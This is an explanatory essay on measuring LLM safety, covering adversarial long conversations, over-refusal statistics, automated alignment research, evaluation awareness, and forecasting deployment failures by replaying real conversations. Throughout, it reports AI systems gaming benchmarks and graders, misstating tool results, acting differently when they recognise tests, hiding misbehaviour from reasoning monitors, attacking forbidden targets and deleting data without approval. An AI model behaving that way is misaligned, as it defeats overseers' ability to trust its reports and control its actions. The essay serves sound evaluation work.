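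Academic work supports the concern about long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three models whose weights anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request for specialised medical advice or dangerous information about weapons. A classifier judged 85–100% of the first replies safe. That share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st.

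As the model's replies got worse, the classifier generally labeled the simulated user's messages as safer, which suggests that the user did not cause the decline by becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They are cautious about this because a harmless-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim. The study also used only two starting prompts, and no human checked the classifier's labels. It shows that safety can decay under sustained pressure, but not how fast it decays for ordinary users.

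### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so developers also give models harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and count the refusals. OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports that Astra improved on both compared with earlier models and was less likely to add judgemental caveats.

The biology results are less favourable. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of the benign ones, up from 1.1%. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found a bigger trade-off. Refusals rose from 66.2% to 82.9% of dangerous requests and from 1% to 4.7% of harmless ones.

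Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous requests are. If one in 1,000 biology questions is dangerous, then at SecureBio's rates the model would refuse 167 more dangerous questions and about 37,000 more harmless ones out of every million. The increase in harmless questions refused is probably smaller in practice, because everyday questions are less likely than test prompts to resemble dangerous ones. One dangerous answer could also do far more damage than thousands of needless refusals.

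Over-refusal can also make a model look more robust than it is. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Automated researchers

Because these tests produce a number, an AI model can run the whole cycle of proposing a training method, trying it and checking the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to Claude Opus 4.8 for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried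 again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a model that improved from 60% to 90% closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method could not win by doing well on only one. They disqualified methods that measurably reduced the model's general knowledge, skill in mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, and a monitor read the code to block methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

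On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of the difference comes from averaging in the weaker human ideas.

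Across all ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

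This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that researchers already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about harm. Anthropic describes such evaluations as proxies for real-world misbehaviour, so closing 85% of the gap on deception benchmarks doesn't mean users would receive 85% fewer deceptive answers. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

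### When scores rise for the wrong reason

A developer who optimises for a test can end up improving little else. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. The researchers also caught cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

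During training, a grader scores the model's answers, and training favours whatever scores highly, including bad answers that the grader fails to catch. For example, a grader that rewards sympathy and a helpline number could teach a model to provide both while ignoring what the person wrote. If a similar grader then runs the final test, the score will rise even if the answers are no better.

OpenAI looked for a related sign in Astra's written reasoning, thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. These became slightly more common during training, though the increase varied between datasets. This makes Astra's better scores weaker evidence but doesn't show that they are false, since a model can think about its grader and still do the task properly. OpenAI compares a test on which a model reasons this way to one whose questions the model saw during training.

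People disagree about how far to discount a good test result. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* argues that such a sudden fall to zero is a warning, because a capable model may recognise when it would be caught. One critic replied that, by this reasoning, any number would count as bad news. The essay answers that a fall of 50–75% would have been reassuring, and that only a near-total fall is suspicious.

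The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to the Astra system card, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its perfect record on OpenAI's test therefore did not extend to a similar situation. The reason is unclear, since Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and such evaluation awareness can change behaviour in either direction.

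### From the model to the product

Even an accurate test of a model leaves out much of what determines how a product behaves. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, illustrate this with two medical tools built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. One may give a dangerous answer where the other doesn't, yet both would get the same score on any test of the model alone.

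They express this as B = f(M, S, C). The deployed system's behaviour (B) depends on the model (M), on the instructions, memory, tools and interface around it (S), and on the setting (C), which includes who uses it, for what and under whose supervision. Knowing M is not enough to work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much S and C matter in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. First, they asked trained coders to check 16 benchmarks for eight features of real interaction, such as whether the model clarifies a vague request. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it. This finding has limited relevance to the harms discussed here, because the benchmarks mostly test things like factual accuracy and general chat quality. Companies' private safety tests may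 cover more.

The second study compared 180 transcripts from three leading models under four set-ups, one of which instructed the model to help users verify its answers. That instruction raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A developer therefore can't assume that a protection tested on one model will work on another.

Companies could object that they already measure their deployed systems. OpenAI estimates rates of undesired responses in production traffic, runs online experiments and continues monitoring after launch, and Anthropic studies real conversations with Claude. Some pre-release tests also include safeguards outside the model. For example, OpenAI tests Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with under-18 protections switched on.

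Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of a model are useful for what they measure, but argue that the evidence for a claim must come from the same level as the claim itself. This objection answers a slightly different charge, that companies look only at models. A company can use measurements of its production traffic to support a claim about its product, whereas a score of 98% on a hard-prompt test supports a claim about the model on those prompts. The two kinds of evidence gave conflicting results on self-harm for the August update to ChatGPT.

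## Forecasting how often a new model will fail in real use

To forecast how many bad answers a new model will give after launch, a developer would have to see how it handles the ordinary mix of conversations before anyone has used it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI approximates this by replaying conversations that people had with an earlier model. They call the method deployment simulation.

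### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes its own reply to the last message, under conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
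4. The team adds any that it finds to its list, freezes the instructions for the AI graders, and counts how many replies each grader flags. That share is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

If someone had sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a divorce, for example, GPT-5.4 might receive the first five exchanges unchanged and write a new answer to the sixth message. The user never sees that answer. Because the sample is random, conversations about divorce, homework and suicide appear about as often as they do in ChatGPT, so the team can calculate a failure rate directly from the simulated replies. The team also doesn't have to write separate prompts for each type of failure.

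### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, including unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcement of delusions and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

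The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used scores on OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which exist for nine of the 20 categories. If a new model scored worse than the previous one, this method predicted a higher rate in real use and estimated how high from the past relationship between scores and real rates. The second method assumed that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

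### Direction and size

To predict whether a failure will become more or less common, the team compares simulated replies from the new model with simulated replies from the old one, so that flaws common to both simulations largely cancel out. In the nine categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard-prompt tests. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. For the 14 smaller changes in the nine categories, the simulation was right for eight and the hard-prompt tests for nine, neither much better than chance.

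Five cases account for the gap between 92% and 54%. Three concern extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the hard-prompt test, so the scores showed no change. The other two concern help with violent crime. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can reveal changes that a saturated test misses, but five cases are too few to establish how large the advantage usually is.

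The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation between forecast and actual rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are around 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, that correlation is about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

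### Where the forecasts failed

In its main test, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the later observations:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample and K is the number the grader flagged. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores especially badly if it is far too low for a fairly common failure. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better).

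The table shows eight of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | No change |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No change |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
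| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation forecast the threefold rise in invented tool results almost exactly. But in all three mental-health categories, the old rate predicted the new one better than the simulation did. Chance could explain two of these misses, because with about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is based on about six replies. Chance can't explain the third, emotional reliance, which was three times as common as forecast.

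The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior occurred 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They point out that the simulation did better when rates changed substantially, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. Those are the changes a developer most needs to anticipate. However, the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong about categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

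The simulation compared more favourably with hard-prompt tests. It came closer to the actual failure rate in six of nine categories and had a better average score (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as a confirmed finding because it corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results. The same comparison using the forecasts registered before release gave p = 0.13.

### An unrealistic simulation or different conversations

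A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to real conversations people had had with it. A perfectly realistic simulation would reproduce the actual failure rate, apart from chance, so any gap beyond chance is environment error. The difference between this simulation's failure rate and the original forecast is traffic error, because only the conversations differ.

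As ratios, the two multiply:

forecast ÷ actual rate = traffic error × environment error

If traffic error doubles a forecast and environment error halves it, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect. An accurate forecast in one category is therefore weak evidence that the simulation works.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed that software.

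OpenAI calls this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. That view is reasonable for models as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came out a few months apart. Traffic error could be much larger for a product with new tools or a new audience, which the study did not test. Replaying only the most recent conversations may reduce this error, since failure rates also drift within a single release.

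### Forecasts for later models

Developers can check for environment error before a launch by simulating the model already in use and comparing its simulated failure rates with its real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour.

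Disallowed responses about mental health were forecast to fall by roughly 40% in real use, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. The drop on a test was again different. In OpenAI's simulated mental-health conversations, the same change of model cut the failure rate by 95%, from 18.0% to 0.9%.

OpenAI also forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and judged the absolute rate acceptable. This was one of only two changes in disallowed content that it called statistically significant. It used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would appear significant by chance.

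Forecasts from different system cards are hard to compare. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the figure at about 56, and the GPT-5.6 card put it at 8.6. OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol side by side, so most of the sixfold drop between their cards must come from changes in how the company simulates or measures violations.

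For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. The fifth step works only if the measurement stays the same until the results have been collected. The forecasts also cover the model without the external safeguards that block some violations, so OpenAI expects fewer violations in the finished product.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would get a good score and still fail with real users. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem by removing many of the clues that the model is being tested.

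To measure how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model classify transcripts as one or the other. It classified 98.9–100% of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". It also classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of production conversations as tests. Many of those production conversations came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

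The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted statements that it was being tested, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in 1.2–26.8% of samples from such tests, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within 2.6 times the production rate.

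The ordinary tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, deception and cheating. They didn't include OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which also use real conversations and so contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. The 98.9–100% figure is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT recognised the self-harm tests as tests.

Evaluation awareness can grow as training continues. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described an OpenAI training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a later one. Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 41–51% of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

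### Simulating agents that use tools

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. Another model then compared real and simulated transcripts and judged which was real. When the simulator had little information, the judge chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from the transcript's date, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

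Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but better behaviour is only one of three possible explanations.

The first is evaluation awareness, which appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original tasks. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out only awareness that a model writes down in its reasoning. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tool errors and unexpected file changes as common triggers of this awareness, in both real use and simulations.

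The monitor relied on written reasoning, which could also have lowered Astra's count. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour, so the monitor may have missed more of it.

### What a replay leaves out

For the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People discussing private matters such as suicidal thoughts may be more likely to use a temporary chat or to opt out of training. If so, the forecasts would be least representative of the conversations in which failures could do the most harm.

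Each replay also covers a single reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, including any careful answers that helped keep the exchange safe. A new model that tends to slip gradually over 50 messages would therefore start each replay from a conversation it might never have produced itself. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Averages across all traffic could also hide a problem confined to long conversations about self-harm.

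The graders' accuracy limits how meaningful the forecasts are. Because the same grader labels replies before and after release, a forecast could match the outcome perfectly even if most of the flags were wrong. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would produce two false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than half of the 3.7 per 100,000 that OpenAI measured for self-harm.

The audit for new kinds of failure has a shorter track record than the forecasts. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that the audit would have caught it before release. It was fairly common, and was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

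The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a failure that appears at least ten times, and one success in hindsight is weak evidence for that.

### A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations

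Some failures are rare enough to escape a simulation and common enough to hurt people. In a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million would happen about ten times a day. If a developer replays a million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million messages, a developer who replays a million messages will see no cases of it about nine times out of ten. If it did appear once, the simulated rate would be one in a million, which is ten times too high. The audit would also have to detect that single reply among a million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about 30 million replays. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and this failure is 50 times rarer than that.

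Williams and colleagues suggest weighting the sample toward conversations where failures are more likely. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations that mention a particular kind of crisis, which are 1 in 1,000 of the total, and that it occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those. Replaying about 30,000 of them would then give the same 95% chance. The developer would still have to search about 30 million conversations to find them, but a classifier that needs little compute could do that.

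This works only if the developer already suspects where the failure lies and old conversations contain the conditions that trigger it. A failure that depends on a new feature might never appear in a replay of conversations from before the feature existed. To find it before release, developers need people or automated attackers to try to make the feature fail.

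## Checking after release whether the change worked

Once people start using a new model, a company can measure the model's failures instead of forecasting them. Comparing failure rates before and after the launch shows whether bad responses have become less common, but it doesn't show why, because companies often change the model, its safeguards and its audience within a few weeks of each other. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT is an example.

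### One update, three measurements

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, which it had trained to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI reported results for three areas, each measured in three ways. The company estimated the change in undesired responses in production traffic. Clinicians rated answers to difficult conversations from the new model and from GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the default in August. An AI grader scored the new version of GPT-5 and the August 15 version on hard-prompt tests with more than 1,000 conversations in each area.

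| Area | Fall in production traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Hard-prompt score, August to October | Fall in hard-prompt failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (psychosis, mania, delusions) | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

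The last column converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates. In mental health, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 65 percentage points, or 89% in relative terms. The 65-point drop matches the 65% fall measured in production traffic only by coincidence.

The measurements differ partly because they used different conversations. The hard-prompt tests for mental health and emotional reliance focus on older models' failures, which leaves more room to improve. OpenAI's scores on the longer-established self-harm tests imply smaller falls in failures, the 47% already mentioned for prompts about intent and 44% for requests for instructions.

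The baselines differ too. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of August's GPT-5. The clinicians would have seen a smaller improvement over that version if it was already better than GPT-4o, and a larger one if it was worse.

August's GPT-5 is also an awkward baseline for emotional reliance. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI made the model's personality "warmer and more familiar" on August 15, after users found the original too reserved. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy, but it did not yet have a test for emotional reliance. If the warmer personality encouraged attachment, part of the 80% fall only undid the effect of a change OpenAI had made seven weeks earlier.

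Finally, clinicians' random mistakes make an improvement look smaller. If the true rate of undesired responses in the conversations they reviewed fell by 65%, from 50% to 17.5%, a clinician who judges 85% of responses correctly would record a fall of about 45%. The clinicians' lower figures are therefore compatible with the estimates from production traffic.

The clinicians' figures are also imprecise, because they rated only 677 responses about mental health. If half came from each model and 40% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired, the 95% confidence interval around the 39% fall would run from about 23% to 51%. Chance could easily explain why self-harm appears to have improved more than the other two areas.

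OpenAI published no sample sizes, margins of error or underlying rates for production traffic, so a 65% fall could mean that undesired responses in risky conversations went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. All three measurements show an improvement. Differences in prompts, baselines and graders are unlikely to have all produced the same false result, but all three measurements rely on OpenAI's own view of a good response.

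### What else changed

OpenAI made several other changes between August 15 and October 27, when it reported the results:

- On September 2, OpenAI, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.
- In late September, the company began testing this router. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that it works message by message and switches models only temporarily.
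- On September 29, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which add content protections to teenagers' accounts.
- On October 3, the day the new model began to roll out, OpenAI also changed the router to send many sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.
- On October 22, it moved people who use ChatGPT without signing in to GPT-5 Instant.

By the time of the report, OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

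Some of these changes could lower the undesired-response rate even if no model improved. When someone who has chosen GPT-4o sends a distressed message, the router can pass it to a model that handles distress better. A break reminder may lead someone to end a session before the model's answers get worse. Adding signed-out users changes the mix of conversations, which could raise or lower the rate.

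OpenAI credits the model update for the drop in mental health and emotional reliance failures, but its self-harm figure also reflects the new safeguards. The hard-prompt results fit that account. Self-harm was the only one of the three areas where failures fell slightly less on the test than in production traffic. That would happen if protections outside the model prevented some of the failures in production. This is only a hint, because the tests and the traffic differ in many other ways.

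The hard-prompt tests are good evidence that the model itself improved. Both versions answered the same prompts, so a change in users can't explain the difference. A filter or router can't explain it either, if OpenAI ran the tests as it described in 2026, without safeguards outside the model.

An outside study adds some support. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use. Both used the same 14 opening prompts, about subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions. In mid-August, bad behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times as common as good ones such as pushing back. By early October, good behaviours were far more common than bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a warning that audits quickly go out of date. OpenAI's October 3 update is a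 likely explanation, since OpenAI describes this version of the API model as the one used in ChatGPT. If so, the improvement appeared without ChatGPT's router or break reminders.

Even the new model combined several changes. Its failure rate on the hard-prompt test for exploitative sexual content fell from 21.5% to 9%. This was unrelated to distress, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had promised improvements in that area. The model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. A company that checks only the responses it meant to improve would miss this kind of side effect.

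### How much rates move on their own

Failure rates also drift when no new model comes out. In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues examined weekly rates within several GPT-5 releases and found that, at the median, the rate varied more within a release than between adjacent releases.

A company that compares the week before a launch with the week after could therefore mistake ordinary drift for the effect of its new model. People's conversations change with the news and the school year, for example. The company may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI did so during these releases, and Williams and colleagues warn that these edits may have caused some of the apparent drift in their comparison.

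The pattern reversed for the most variable kinds of misbehaviour, those above the 75th percentile, where changes between releases were larger than the variation within them. Drift is therefore a better explanation for small changes than for large ones, and the changes OpenAI reported in October were large. Falls of 65% and 80% mean that undesired responses became about a third and a fifth as common. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content between adjacent releases that Williams and colleagues list, only four were threefold or more, and all four were increases.

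Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all of the October improvement. The comparison is rough, however, because the study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 in all kinds of conversation, while the October update changed how the Instant version behaved in sensitive conversations.

### Replaying the same conversations

Developers can use replay to explain a change after release as well as to forecast one beforehand. If the old and new models answer the same past conversations, any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the model.

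Running both models with and without a new safeguard can also separate the two causes. Imagine that 1,000 risky conversations produce these numbers of undesired responses:

| | Without the router | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 60 |
| New model | 50 | 35 |

Together, the two changes prevent 65 undesired responses. If the company counts the new model first, it attributes 50 of them to the model and 15 to the router. If it counts the router first, it attributes 40 to the router and 25 to the model. Both splits are valid because either change alone would have prevented some of the same responses. The company can avoid choosing between them by publishing all four numbers.

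For replay, the company needs conversations it has permission to use, working copies of the old model and safeguards, and the same grader throughout. Replay is easy to justify ethically because no user receives the worse answer. Its main weakness is that the user can't react. For example, a break reminder works by persuading someone to stop, so replaying the model's next reply wouldn't show whether it worked.

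### Randomised comparisons

To include people's reactions, a company can run an A/B test, giving the new model to a random group of users while the rest keep the old one. Both groups have a similar mix of users and experience the same news and holidays, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. The company should keep each account on one model, because a person who switched would carry memories and expectations from one to the other.

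The worst failures are rare, which makes reductions hard to detect. GPT-5.2 gives unsafe help with self-harm in about five of every 100,000 replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, a company would need roughly 940,000 replies in each group, even with a perfect grader. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 30 million per group.

Common failures are much easier to measure this way. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time in A/B tests before its release. About 3,000 replies in each group would be enough to detect a drop to half that rate.

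A month after the October update, OpenAI had trouble measuring sensitive conversations precisely because they are rare. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports "wide error bars" on A/B measurements of these conversations. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than October's GPT-5 on the hard-prompt test but slightly better with real users. On emotional reliance, it appeared worse in both. OpenAI had low confidence in both real-user results, so it released the model and kept measuring.

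In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on the hard-prompt tests in all three areas. But emotional reliance in real use later rose with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so those gains did not show that the problem was solved either.

### Staged releases and time series

A company that plans to give everyone a new model can estimate its effect by releasing it first to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the users still waiting. Suppose the undesired-response rate falls from 10% to 4% in the first group, and from 10% to 8% over the same weeks among those waiting. The new model can't have caused the two-point fall among those waiting, so the company subtracts it from the first group's six-point fall, leaving an estimated reduction of four percentage points.

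This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when the order of release isn't random. For example, ChatGPT's signed-out users received GPT-5 Instant 19 days after the October update began, but they may use the chatbot quite differently from people with accounts. The delay between groups also has to be long enough to observe the failure. A two-day rollout leaves little time to count something that happens a few times in 100,000 replies.

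When everyone receives a change at once, a company can use an interrupted time series. It measures the rate every week for a long period before and after the release, and fits an equation such as:

rate = starting level + trend × weeks elapsed + jump at release + change in trend × weeks since release

The last two terms are zero until the release. If undesired responses were already falling by one per 100,000 each week, the equation counts that decline as part of the earlier trend, not as an effect of the new model. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this approach to study an online community for people with AI partners. It separated the immediate effect of GPT-5's launch on the community's mood and topics from any gradual change afterwards.

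Sending identical prompts every day removes another source of uncertainty, because the mix of users can't change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with several chatbots. When the French company Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface in September 2026, its chatbot's average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and the ratings it gave fell. The change happened in a single step rather than gradually, which ties it to the move but doesn't show whether Mistral had changed the model, its instructions or both.

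A time series of overall rates cannot separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. OpenAI, for example, changed its router on the same day it began to roll out its new model. The measurement must also stay the same throughout, and OpenAI warned in October that its future figures might not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools were still evolving.

### When withholding a protection is unethical

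Randomised and staged designs both leave some people without the change for a while, which is easy to defend when nobody knows whether the change will help. For example, a warmer tone might comfort lonely users or make them more dependent, and trying it on a small group first limits any harm.

Withholding a protection from some users is much harder to defend once there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm. If a filter reliably blocks instructions for suicide, a company should not switch it off for half its users to measure how many more are harmed. Chatbot users also may not know they are in an experiment, whereas people in a medical trial agree to take part knowing they may not receive the treatment.

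A company can compare two versions of a filter, so that everyone has some protection, or replay past conversations without showing anyone the new answers. If technical limits force a gradual rollout, the company can choose at random who gets the filter first without adding delay. In any live experiment, it can decide in advance what result would make it stop.

### An update that passed its tests

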